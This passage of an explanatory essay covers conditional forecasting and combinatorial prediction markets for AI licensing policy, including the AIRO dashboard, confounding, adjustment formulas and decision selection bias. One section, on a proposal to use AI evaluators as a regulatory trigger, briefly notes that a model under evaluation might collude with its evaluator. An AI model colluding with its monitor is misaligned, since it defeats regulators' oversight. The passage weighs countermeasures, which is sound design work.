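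Real outcomes are a poor test of these forecasts. Only one of the 1,024 branches will happen, so at most one forecast can be checked against what happened.

### Replaying a simulated world

The institute's researchers are getting round this with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build up rival countries over thousands of years. They can save a game, change one thing and play on, as often as they like. A test on whether a trade embargo leads to war, to take an invented case, could go like this:

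1. From one saved position, the researchers run 1,000 games and let the players decide whether to impose an embargo. The share of embargo games that end in war is the correct conditional forecast.
2. From the same position, they impose the embargo in 500 games and forbid it in 500. The difference in the share of wars is the embargo's effect.
3. They show an AI the saved position, ask for both numbers, and score the answers.

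If players impose embargoes mainly on neighbours they already distrust, the conditional forecast will make embargoes look more dangerous than they are. A system that gives the same answer when asked what embargoes cause has failed to account for that existing distrust.

Alexander acknowledges that forecasting real countries is harder than forecasting a game. The hope is that accuracy drops similarly in both as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal. The game could still overstate the AI's ability, because *Freeciv*, unlike Congress, has fixed rules that a model may have learned in training. Even so, a system that confuses conditional and causal questions in a game is unlikely to separate them in politics. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also benchmarks forecasts about simulated worlds.

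### AIRO

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard of catastrophic-risk forecasts made entirely by AI models. The forecasts update weekly (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Each model does its own web research, then submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

AIRO reports the median forecast of the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the first four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. OpenAI made two of them and Anthropic the other two, so the forecasts come from models made by two companies that a licensing law would regulate.

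A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares AIRO's forecasts of 10 September with answers that the institute's panel of human experts gave to similar questions in May and June:

| Catastrophe by | AIRO, caused by AI | Experts, caused by AI | AIRO, any cause | Experts, any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
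| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models estimated higher risks than the experts did and attributed a larger share of the risk to AI. Their estimates also differed from each other. For 2050, Opus 5's was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. AIRO also covers smaller harms, including epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI, at thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

Each model first forecasts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk of catastrophe assuming the score is higher or lower than it had forecast. The median forecast of the top score for 10 March 2027 was 176. When the models assumed a score at their own 75th percentile, which they had forecast a 25% chance of exceeding, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise a risk of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

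The human panel's estimates for 2030 differed by a factor of more than twelve between slow and rapid progress. The two ratios are compatible because the panel compared two very different scenarios, whereas AIRO's condition is a moderately good six months for AI developers.

The institute presents these conditional forecasts as a way to study how capabilities and policies affect risk. Like the human panel's forecasts, they also include the effects of whatever else tends to accompany rapid progress. The launch white paper adds preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios, which may be confounded in the same way.

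### AI traders in a combinatorial market

A sponsor could set a combinatorial market's opening prices by putting the seven questions about W, T and H to several AI models and averaging their answers. Good opening prices accounted for much of the 2012 election market's accuracy, and for AI licensing a model's estimates are probably better than a sponsor's guess.

AI agents could also trade. With b at $10,000, the researcher's edit of H given T from 0.298 to 0.20 earns an average of only $55 over all futures, even if 0.20 is correct, which is too little for an expert to study licensing. An agent whose forecast cost $8 would make a profit on average, provided it could leave a deposit of $3,988 in place until the question settled. With b at $1,000, it would earn about $5, less than the forecast cost.

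An agent could also split a bet on H given T into the two smaller edits that leave the probability of W unchanged, with almost no extra effort. When news arrives, agents could update dozens of related conditionals that human traders would leave out of date.

The LMSR also gives no reward for copying the market price. A trader who leaves the price unchanged earns b × ln(1) = 0, so only agents that improve on the price make money on average.

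### Errors that models share

A market combines opinions well when traders make different mistakes. AI systems learn from much the same text, and their answers can be very similar. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares answers from 241 models with those of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question:

| | AI models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
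| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

Newer models agreed with one another even more closely. Nobody knows the right answer, so the models may be closer to it than the researchers are. But someone who saw 241 traders settle near 10% would think the question much less open than the researchers do.

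The Metaculus tournaments support the same conclusion. In the summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Adding weak bots probably caused most of the decline, but the errors in a large crowd of AI forecasters plainly didn't cancel out.

In an LMSR market, copies of one model can also move a price further than a single trader's deposit allows. Four accounts running the same model, each with $1,000, could lower the market's probability of H given T from 0.298 to 0.20, which one such account could not do alone. The trading record would appear to show four people agreeing, although the trades all reflected one model's opinion. A sponsor could cap the combined stake of accounts that use the same model, but would have to find out which model each account uses.

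### Forecasts of AI that run too slow

Forecasters have a poor record on AI, the subject of every question in this market. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since done so. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a general problem, and one missed forecast at 5% proves little. But the biorisk panel also underestimated AI, expecting it to match expert virologists years later than it did, and repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck.

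This kind of error would distort the estimate of a law's effect. In the invented example, the law cuts the chance of major harm by 10 percentage points after an early incident and by 2 points otherwise. If the models give W a 0.3 chance, the average cut is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 points. If AI is advancing faster than the models forecast and the true chance is 0.5, the cut is 6 points. The models would understate the law's benefit by more than a quarter, even though their forecasts for each branch were correct.

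### Forecasts as a regulatory trigger

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving AI forecasts a formal role in regulation because most existing proposals act once a model has shown a dangerous ability, which may be too late. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI "evaluators" with read-only access to each leading company's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would separately forecast the chance of specific disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead if the company carried on as planned. A forecast above a set level would trigger a pause in development and a human audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

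This would be a form of licensing. Companies above a compute or capability threshold would need authorisation for any training run or release whose forecast risk exceeded the limit. Abaluck doesn't settle on a limit, though a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly call for immediate action.

Abaluck wants every forecast worded as precisely as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 through its API before 1 June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. Judges could easily check whether the condition was met, but they might argue for years over whether access to GPT-7 was a substantial cause.

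Such a forecast can't be checked against a track record of disasters, so Abaluck would first test the evaluators on frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents. The evaluators would have to beat superforecasters and prediction markets on these before regulators relied on them. This comparison would show whether inside information helps. However, skill at predicting release dates is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting epidemics. Until the evaluators match superforecasters, Abaluck would have superforecasters supplement them.

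The plan also gives companies and their models a reason to deceive. A company might hide research from the evaluators to avoid a pause, which Abaluck would punish with civil and criminal penalties. A model under evaluation might collude with the evaluator, especially if both are versions of the same system. Abaluck would use evaluators from several sources and keep companies from learning which ones. The evaluators would run in secure environments and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators, so that one company's model couldn't leak another's code.

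Abaluck recognises that regulators would ideally know how each possible rule changes the risk. The proposed forecasts would give them the risk of carrying on, which can justify acting without showing which action to take. A combinatorial market could add forecasts conditional on particular rules. Abaluck also wants the evaluators to use market prices as an input, including prices from markets inside the companies, where employees trade with money given to them for that purpose. If the evaluators' probabilities were public, traders would use them too. The market's and evaluators' probabilities could then converge without either group having learned anything new, and a regulator who treated their agreement as confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice.

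## Why a conditional price can misstate a policy's effect

Markets, expert panels and AI systems can all forecast the chance of major harm with and without a licensing law. In the invented example, the forecasts are 29.8% with the law and 17.7% without it, so the law appears to raise the chance of harm by 12 percentage points when it actually reduces it.

### Two ways to average

The law cuts the chance of harm by a fifth, whether or not a serious incident has happened by the end of 2027:

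| | Futures with the law | Futures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm after an early incident | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance of harm with no early incident | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Share of these futures with an early incident | 68% | 19% |
| Conditional forecast of harm | 0.298 | 0.177 |

Incidents push Congress to act, so an incident comes first in most futures where the law passes. The conditional forecasts therefore compare a mostly dangerous group of futures with a mostly calm one. The early incident, W, is a confounder because it influences both the law and later harm. Forecasters at the 2023 Metaculus workshop expected incidents to make regulation more likely. They gave US compute restrictions a 30% chance after a moderate catastrophe and 10% otherwise.

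To isolate the law's effect, an analyst has to give both columns the same mix of futures. W has a 0.3 chance overall, so the chance of harm is

0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.176 with the law

0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.220 without it

On this calculation, the law lowers the risk by 4.4 points.

The misleading 12-point gap combines a difference in danger with the law's real benefit. In the futures where Congress passes the law, the chance of harm would have been 37.3% without it, 19.6 points higher than in the calmer futures where the law doesn't pass. The law lowers that chance by 7.5 points, which leaves the 12-point gap. The reduction is larger than the law's average effect of 4.4 points because the law prevents more harm where the danger is greater.

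### The adjustment formula

The calculation is an instance of a general formula:

P(H if T is imposed) = the sum over w of P(H given T, w) × P(w)

Here w stands for each possible answer to the questions the analyst holds fixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the left side as P(H given do(T)), where "do" marks an action rather than an observation. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) gives Pearl's test for when the formula holds, called the "back-door criterion". A back-door path is a route from the policy to the outcome that starts with something influencing the policy, such as law ← incident → harm. The fixed questions must block every such path. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field, explains that they must also exclude anything the policy affects. So the formula gives the effect of licensing only if w captures every common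 cause of the law and the harm.

An analyst can sometimes estimate a policy's effect despite a hidden common cause of the policy and the outcome. If the policy works entirely through a step that people can observe, the analyst can combine the policy's effect on that step with the step's effect on the outcome. Pearl calls this the front-door formula. For example, if licensing reduced harm only by reducing the number of dangerous models on the market, the analyst would need the law's effect on releases and the effect of releases on harm. But the method fails if a common cause also influences the step directly. It probably would here, because a serious incident might lead companies to hold models back even without a law.

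### What a combinatorial market can supply

In the example, the formula needs the chance of W and the four chances of harm in the table. Sun and colleagues note that traders can edit any part of a combinatorial market's joint distribution, so the market holds all five numbers, including the chance of harm given both the law and an early incident. Anyone can read off these numbers and apply the formula.

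A pair of called-off bets on H, one with the law and one without, gives only the two averages. Even combined with the 22% chance of the law, these barely constrain the law's effect. In 6.56% of futures, Congress passes the law and harm occurs. If the law were imposed everywhere, harm would occur in those futures and in anywhere from none to all of the 78% where Congress would not have passed it, so the chance of harm lies between 6.56% and 84.56%. By the same reasoning, the chance of harm with no law anywhere lies between 13.8% and 35.8%. The law could therefore lower the chance of harm by as much as 29 percentage points or raise it by as much as 71.

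Changing what the bets pay doesn't help. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight proved a version of this in the 2025 essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, for a market that cancels all bets if the price ends below some level. Two traders who agree about the futures in which the bets stand but disagree about the rest expect the same profit from every bet, whatever the payout rule, so the disagreement can't show up in any price. The adjustment formula gets past this only by assuming that, among futures with the same answer to W, those with the law and those without it are alike in everything else that affects harm.

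In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H (2015) considered using separate markets to supply the terms, but thought it impractical because the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of common causes, people may disagree about what those causes are, and expert opinion may change while bets are open, which would force the exchange to list everything again. A market with one joint distribution reduces these problems, since traders use a single pool of money and the sponsor can add a question partway through, but it doesn't settle which common causes to include.

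A combinatorial market also doesn't bring traders to every branch. The licensing law passes without an early incident in only 7% of futures, so bets on that branch are refunded 93% of the time. Yet the branch's price gets 70% of the weight in the adjusted forecast with the law. If thin trading left that price at 0.13 instead of 0.08, the estimated benefit of licensing would fall from 4.4 percentage points to 0.9.

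The sponsor also has no simple way to pay someone who knows only that the law helps. In *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, Bailey (2025) concludes that no bet reliably makes money for a trader who knows that one option is better than another but not how likely either is to turn out well. Bailey would replace called-off bets with four linked contracts, like those in Hanson's 1996 example, so that traders could take profits early and bet on the decision itself. This would make the market better for traders, but dividing its prices would still give the same two averages. An analyst who wants to adjust for W needs eight contracts.

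### When a common cause is missing from the list

Suppose Congress is sometimes led by people who are careful about technology. They are more likely to pass a licensing law, and they also fund safety research and enforce existing rules, which makes harm less likely. Suppose too that the licensing law itself does nothing. There is an even chance of a careful leadership, whether or not an early incident happens:

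| Early incident | Leadership | Chance of the law | Chance of harm, with or without the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | careful | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| yes | not careful | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| no | careful | 0.15 | 0.062 |
| no | not careful | 0.05 | 0.134 |

These numbers produce the same eight probabilities for W, T and H as before, so every market price is the same and the adjusted estimate is still a 4.4-point reduction, but the true effect is zero. More trading on W, T and H can't reveal which case holds. The sponsor would need a question about how careful the leadership is, which is hard to word so that a panel of judges can settle it. A proxy, such as the budget for safety research, would remove only part of the error.

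*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives a real example of the same problem. A play-money market put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, with an implied chance of 5.4% if it didn't. Shooting down Russian aircraft could well start a nuclear war, so the no-fly zone itself may cause most of the gap. But declaring one would also show that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought and more likely to take other risks.

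News can have the same effect on a price. In July 2026 a scandal raised the market's chance that Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine, would drop out from 9% to 96%, and the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) divides the 9-point rise by 0.87, the increase in the probability that he would leave, and concludes that Platner was lowering the party's chance by about 10 points. As the post acknowledges, this assumes that the news affected the race only by making Platner more likely to leave. If the scandal had also lowered any replacement's chance by 5 points, the gain from replacing Platner before it broke would have been about 16 points. The post proposes trading the two conditional contracts directly. Analysts would then not have to work out the prices themselves, but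 traders would still price in whatever else they would infer from Platner's departure.

### Questions that should stay off the list

Adding more questions to the adjustment can also make it worse. *Causal Inference* warns that adjusting for something that happens after the policy may introduce bias. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) works out the size of this bias for linear models and separates the part that comes from blocking a path through which the policy affects the outcome from the parts with other sources.

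Controlling for the route through which a law works is the easier mistake to see. Suppose that, in futures with no early incident, the law halves the chance that a company releases a dangerous model, from 50% to 25%. Harm has a 14% chance after such a release and a 6% chance otherwise. The law then cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 8%, as in the original example. If the analyst holds dangerous releases fixed, the law appears to do nothing, because it reduces harm only by preventing those releases.

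The bias can also run the other way and make a useless law look good. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or mildly dangerous in 2029, and that harm follows in 30% or 10% of cases whatever the law. The law makes companies report incidents, so reports become more common at both levels of danger:

| | With the law | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a report if AI is very dangerous | 90% | 50% |
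| Chance of a report if AI is mildly dangerous | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of harm, given a report | 22.9% | 26.7% |
| Chance of harm, given no report | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| Chance of harm overall | 20% | 20% |

An analyst who adjusted for reports would find that the law cuts the risk by almost 4 points. Without the law, a report usually means something is badly wrong, but with it, companies report minor problems too. The analyst would therefore be comparing very dangerous futures without the law to milder ones with it. Statisticians call the report a collider because both the law and the underlying danger affect it.

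Even W could be partly a result of the law. T only requires the law to be in force on 31 December 2028, so Congress could pass it early in 2027 and it could prevent an incident that autumn. The example assumes this never happens, but a real sponsor should word T to cover only laws that take effect in 2028.

### Does the bias vanish just before the decision?

Hanson has discussed this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, since 1999. Since 2015, the dispute has been about how often it matters and whether a careful sponsor can avoid it.

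Anders_H's example shows that the problem can arise even when all traders have the same information. A reliable demon tells everyone that the world is in one of seven equally likely states. North Korea's ruler falls in three of them, and the choice of US president doesn't affect whether North Korea bombs an American city in any of them. The chance of an attack is 2/7 whichever candidate the voters are made to choose. But the ruler's survival also affects the election, so the chance given that Hillary Clinton wins is 1/3 and the chance given that Jeb Bush wins is 1/4. The conditional prices will therefore differ between the candidates, even though every trader knows that the choice doesn't affect the chance of an attack.

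A commenter asked when people would learn whether the ruler had fallen. If they knew before the election, the two prices would match by election day. Anders_H replied that the problem arises for bets placed before the news, which is very close to Hanson's account in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives the example of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only the range of possible share values with and without the executive, while the board knows the exact values. Dismissal is better on average across everything traders think possible, but when each option is averaged only over the cases in which the board would choose it, keeping the executive looks better.

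Hanson built that example as a worst case and calls the problem "rare overall" after trying other relationships between the two values. This suggests that many boards would still get good advice, but it doesn't show how often legislatures would, since their decisions follow events that also affect the outcome.

As remedies, Hanson proposes letting insiders trade or publish what they know, announcing the time of the decision, reading prices over a short period just before it, and paying more for information ahead of that period. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would open a market before each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options.

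The remedy works well in the licensing example if W is the only common cause. By the time Congress votes in 2028, everyone knows whether there was an incident, so the two conditional prices are either 40% and 50% or 8% and 10%, and the gap between them is the law's effect.

The drawback is that a committee drafting the bill in 2027 needs the forecast sooner. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* in January 2026, Scott Alexander suggested opening a second set of markets on what the conditional prices will be the day before the decision. In his example, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil, which would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances of re-election. Democrats would raise growth by 3 points more than Republicans whether or not anyone strikes oil. Ordinary conditional markets show a gap of 1.4 points, and the second set shows 3. For licensing, the second set would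 forecast 17.6% and 22.0%, the same numbers as the adjustment formula. Nobody would have to name W as a common cause, because the later price would automatically reflect any public event that matters.

Prices on the eve of the vote would not reflect private information. Alexander mentions the case in which voters privately feel better off before any statistics show it. The example of the careful leadership is more serious for AI policy. If traders can't tell what kind of leaders they have, the prices will still be 40% and 50%, or 8% and 10%, even though the law does nothing. Hanson's answer would be to let congressional staff trade, since they may know how their employers will vote and why. But they would have to be willing to bet on it, and the sponsor of a public market could find it hard to let them.

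Dynomight pressed Hanson under the 2025 essay to state the assumptions under which prices converge on the effect of an action. Hanson replied that prices converge on whichever estimate wins bets, and that this is the estimate to use for decisions. He added that he was taking no position on whether decisions call for the evidential or the causal probability, which leaves the main question unanswered. He writes more clearly in his blog posts that the two estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack.

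*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* defends decision markets differently. EDT is evidential decision theory, under which people choose the action that would be the best news to learn they had taken. The post accepts that ordinary conditional prices lead to choices of this kind, but argues that real decision-makers are partly unpredictable, which already brings prices closer to the true effect. In the licensing example, however, the conditional forecasts would still be in the wrong order even if Congress decided by coin toss half the time, at 21% with the law and 19% without it. The post mainly proposes making some decisions random on purpose, which raises the separate problem of who would agree to it.

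### The coin market

Dynomight's 2025 essay also argued that letting the market decide does not guarantee that prices will rank the options correctly. In its example, coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that this result is heads. Whichever coin has the higher price is flipped. Bets on that coin pay $1 for heads, and bets on the other are cancelled.

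Bailey turned this into a real market on Manifold and added a rule that everyone would learn the nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed. If B is all heads, its price goes to $1, B is flipped, and its holders collect $1. If B is all tails, its price collapses, A is flipped instead, and B's holders get their money back. A B contract therefore pays $1 whenever it isn't refunded, so a trader should pay close to $1 for it even though B is slightly worse than A.

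The market behaved almost exactly as Dynomight had predicted. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, B's price soon rose to 90%. Another user opened more markets to try to correct it, but the gap remained. Hanson accepts that the price was far from 59 cents and that relying on a naive reading of it would be a mistake.

The experiment shows that traders respond to refunds as theory predicts, but it doesn't show the market leading to a bad decision. A market that decides after the reveal flips B if B is certain to land heads and A otherwise, which gives heads 83.6% of the time, compared with 60% for always flipping A. It would be a mistake to flip B immediately based on its price before the reveal.

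Dynomight therefore described a harder version, in which the market may close without warning. Every day someone draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 settles the market, a 2 reveals coin B's nature, and anything else changes nothing. The first two events are equally likely to come first, which gives B a fair price of about 74 cents. If the market closes before the reveal, it flips B, which then has a 59% chance of heads, and it would do so even if A's chance were 70%. Hanson's suggestion for this case includes an option to wait.

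According to the Manifold newsletter, the test was too artificial to show a fundamental flaw. The test needed exact odds, a scheduled revelation about one option, and an automatic rule for acting on the market's price. The newsletter compares the result to gerrymandering, which can make elections go badly wrong but which nobody treats as a reason to give them up. A bill in Congress lacks exact odds and an automatic rule, but scheduled revelations are common enough, such as an official report on the dangers of AI due a month before the vote. The newsletter also describes a second test, in which a crowd used conditional markets to play rock-paper-scissors against one user and won 4–3. The writer doesn't treat that as meaningful evidence, and a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

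### Does choosing well need unbiased prices?

An official choosing between options needs to know which is best, but not by how much. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues this for decisions based on data. Confounding doesn't change the decision if the biased estimate falls on the same side of the cut-off as the true effect. Correcting the bias can even lead to worse decisions, because the corrected estimate is noisier. The licensing market has the same trade-off between bias and noise, because the adjusted forecast depends heavily on a branch that few people would bet on.

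The argument works best for options that tend to be adopted in the same circumstances. Suppose Congress might instead pass a weaker law that cuts the risk by a tenth, and that incidents raise its chance of passing in the same proportions as the stronger law's. The conditional forecast of harm is then 33.5% with the weaker law and 29.8% with the stronger one. Both forecasts are too high, but they are in the right order, so a committee could use them to choose between two drafts. The committee could not use them to decide whether to legislate at all, because the forecast without a law is 17.7%, which makes both laws look harmful.

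A commenter on Dynomight's essay made a related defence of markets that decide, using the example of a market on cancer treatments, one of which is cutting off the patient's left leg. This is the best choice only if certain tests come back a particular way, which has a 1% chance. Traders will overpay for it while it looks unlikely to win, because they get refunds unless the tests justify it. But once it gets close to having the highest price, buyers risk having their bets stand without those test results, so they should sell. The prices of unlikely options are therefore unreliable, but the winner may still be right. Dynomight replied with the two-coin example. The commenter answered that traders overpay for a worse option only while their own bids don't cause the market to choose it. That seems right for a single trader making the final bid, but in the version with a random closing date,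 B still has the highest price, at 74 cents, because the possible reveal keeps it worth buying.

### Can a market create its own confounder?

In these examples the common cause, such as a coin's nature or a ruler's fall, comes from outside the market. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (January 2026) argues that traders can create one. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that a country builds such things only when its economy is strong, approval is evidence of a strong economy, and the contract for welfare with the bull trades above the contract for welfare without it. The reverse happens with a useful bailout, because its approval suggests that a crisis is coming. A licensing law is like the bailout, since its passage suggests that AI has become dangerous.

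In an invented example of the argument's model, good and bad times are equally likely, with welfare of 1.0 and 0.5, and the bull statue lowers welfare by 0.1 in either case. The market approves it 70% of the time in good times and 30% in bad. Expected welfare is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.75 given approval, and 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 given rejection. Because expected welfare is higher given approval, the country builds the statue even though it lowers welfare.

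According to the essay, this defeats Hanson's remedies, because approval would still tell traders about one another's information even if the market made the decision or officials could trade. By its reasoning, the bias should be worst when information is scattered, which is when a market should be most useful. The belief should also sustain itself, because the bull goes ahead mostly in good times, so a trader who ignores the belief and sells the bull contract loses money.

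The model's weak point is that it assumes the 70% and 30% instead of deriving them. If the market approves whatever has the higher price, and the bull's price is always higher, it will approve the bull in bad times as well as good. Approval then gives no information about which times these are, and the bull's advantage should disappear. Traders could still avoid the rejection contract out of habit, because they are never proved wrong if the bull is always approved. But a trader with enough money could buy that contract until the bull was rejected, and then profit when welfare turned out higher than the price implied. So the argument seems strongest for markets with many small traders and scattered information, and weaker where one well-funded trader can change the result. Nobody has tested this on a real policy.

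The essay's only evidence from practice comes from Ford, which ran internal markets in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like particular car features if the company tested them. A study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that features trading at low and intermediate prices did much worse than their prices implied. The essay suggests that traders may have assumed any feature Ford bothered to test must have some merit, but describes this evidence as limited. The study includes another possible explanation, which is that Ford may have cancelled bets on features it never showed to customers. If so, nobody could make money by betting against a feature Ford was about to drop, and that alone would have kept its price too high.

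## Policies that are never adopted

In the invented example, there is a 78% chance that no federal licensing law is in force at the end of 2028. The market refunds every bet on harm under the law if that happens. A trader who is right about the law's consequences therefore usually earns nothing.

### The reward for being right

With b at $10,000, the researcher who lowers the chance of major harm under the law from 0.298 to 0.20 must deposit $3,988 for an expected gain of $55, a return of 1.4%. The exchange holds the deposit for about two years, until the judges settle T, and for another three years if the law is in force. At 4% a year, the same money would earn an average of $444 in interest over that time.

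The general rule follows from the LMSR's profit formula, with a profit of zero in futures without the law. If a trader moves the chance of H given T from x to y and believes that y is correct, the average over all futures is

expected gain = P(T) × b × D(y, x)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy, and P(T) is the trader's own probability for the law. Halving the chance of the law halves the gain, but the deposit stays the same because it depends only on b and the two prices.

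| Chance of the law | Expected gain | Return on the deposit | Prices not worth correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $124 | 3.1% | 13% to 29% |
| 22% | $55 | 1.4% | 10% to 34% |
| 5% | $12 | 0.3% | 3% to 51% |
| 1% | $2 | 0.06% | near 0% to 84% |

The last column assumes that the true chance of harm is 20% and that a trader spends $100 worth of time working this out. For a law with a 1% chance of being adopted, the price could stay at 70% for years without anyone having a reason to correct it. An analyst couldn't tell whether that price reflected traders' beliefs or was left over from the sponsor's opening guess.

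Adjusting for confounders makes this worse, because the adjusted forecast depends heavily on the branch with the law but no early incident, which has a probability of only 0.07. If that branch's price were 0.13 when it should be 0.08, the error would hide most of the law's benefit, but a trader who corrected it would earn an average of $8.80 on a deposit of $4,855.

Each yes/no question added to the adjustment doubles the number of branches. With W and five more questions, the futures in which the law is adopted split into 64 branches with an average probability of 0.3%. Correcting an error as large as the researcher's in one of them would be worth about 85 cents. Someone who corrected all 64 would still earn about $55, but would need a separate estimate for each branch.

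### Strict laws leave no record

A sponsor needs 84 settled forecasts for a basic accuracy check. Collecting them takes, on average, 168 conditional questions if each policy has a 50% chance of adoption, 1,680 if each has a 5% chance, and 8,400 if each has a 1% chance. Strict policies tend to be less likely to be adopted. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. Conditional markets on the effects of both bills would have refunded every bet on SB 1047 and kept the bets on SB 53 in force.

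Traders would have reason to forecast the effects of a mild bill accurately but would mostly ignore a strict bill that is unlikely to pass, so a legislator comparing the two could not rely equally on both prices. The few strict laws that pass may also be unrepresentative. Congress is most likely to pass them after a disaster, so forecasts of their effects would settle mainly in dangerous years.

### Making the bets worth placing

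A sponsor can run a separate market maker for H given T, with a larger b to make up for the small chance that a bet will count. With b at $45,455 ($10,000 / 0.22), the researcher's expected gain rises to $248. The sponsor pays only if the law passes, so its average cost is the same as it would be with b at $10,000 for a law that is certain to pass.

A law with a 1% chance would need a b of $1 million, and the sponsor would have to keep about $1.2 million in reserve in case the law passed and harm followed. The trader's deposit grows in proportion to b, from $18,127 at a 22% chance to about $399,000 at 1%, so the return on it doesn't improve. People with little money would also lose influence. With b at $45,455, someone with $1,000 could lower the price only from 29.8% to 29.2%.

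Interest on deposits compensates bettors for having their money tied up. The exchange can hold the deposits in government bonds and pass on the yield, which costs the sponsor little. The $55 then comes on top of the interest. Interest matters even for laws that are likely to pass, because without it the researcher would earn only 6.2% over five years even if the law were certain to pass. But a professional who expects to earn 10% a year elsewhere would still be worse off betting, even with interest.

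Asset reuse can also raise the return on a deposit, because it lets the researcher bet on the chance of harm without the law too. Suppose they put that chance at 0.12 and the market estimate is 0.177. The same $3,988 covers both edits, because exactly one of them will count, and the expected gain rises from $55 to $150. Traders such as AI agents, which have opinions on many questions, therefore have an advantage over a specialist who knows only about licensing.

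Lottery collateral would shrink the deposit a trader has to make. The trader needs the money only if the bet counts, so they could pledge a claim that pays only in that case. This suits a market where bets stand only if a random draw selects the policy, say one time in 200. A claim that pays $1 if the policy is drawn should cost about half a cent, so covering a possible loss of $3,988 would cost about $20.

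Selling such claims would be fairly safe, because no buyer can know the result of the draw in advance. Suppose a provider sells one $3,988 claim in each of 100 markets with independent draws. There is a 99.8% chance that at most three will pay out, so a reserve of about $12,000 is nearly always enough, whereas covering every claim would take almost $400,000.

Legislation is a harder case because Congress doesn't act at random. A claim that pays $3,988 if the licensing law passes should cost about $877, and the buyer has a 78% chance of losing that money. Buying it is therefore a bet on Congress, which the researcher wanted to avoid. Congressional staff could buy claims when they knew the price was too low. A single disaster could also lead Congress to pass several bills at once, so a provider who sold claims on all of them would need a much larger reserve. The market maker is also a poor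 source of these claims because buying 3,988 contracts on T would raise its price from 22% to about 30%.

### Nearer laws and later judges

A sponsor could instead ask about laws that are more likely to pass. T counts only a federal law, but the sponsor could ask whether any of ten named states or countries will require a regulator's approval before release. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 65%. Most bets would then stand, and forecasters would build a track record.

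But that record would concern a different kind of law. A company could withhold a model from one small country and release it everywhere else, so the law would hardly change the chance of H, which counts harm anywhere in the world. Any sizeable gap between the two conditional prices would come mostly from confounding. Narrower outcomes, such as how long approvals take or how many developers apply, would be more useful. They would help forecast the burden of a federal law, though they would be less informative about its effect on harm.

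Another option is to let a panel settle the bets after the fact. Suppose a contract on "major harm if Congress imposes the law" works like this:

- If the law is in force, the contract pays $1 for harm and nothing otherwise.
- If there is no law and no harm occurs, it pays nothing.
- If there is no law and harm occurs, a panel studies the event and estimates the chance that it would have happened under the law. The contract pays that amount.

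In the invented example, the law prevents a fifth of major harm events, so a well-informed panel would award 80 cents on average. The fair price is 0.22 × 0.298 + 0.78 × 0.177 × 0.80, or 17.6 cents. This is the causal forecast from the adjustment formula, and the market produces it without refunds or a list of confounders.

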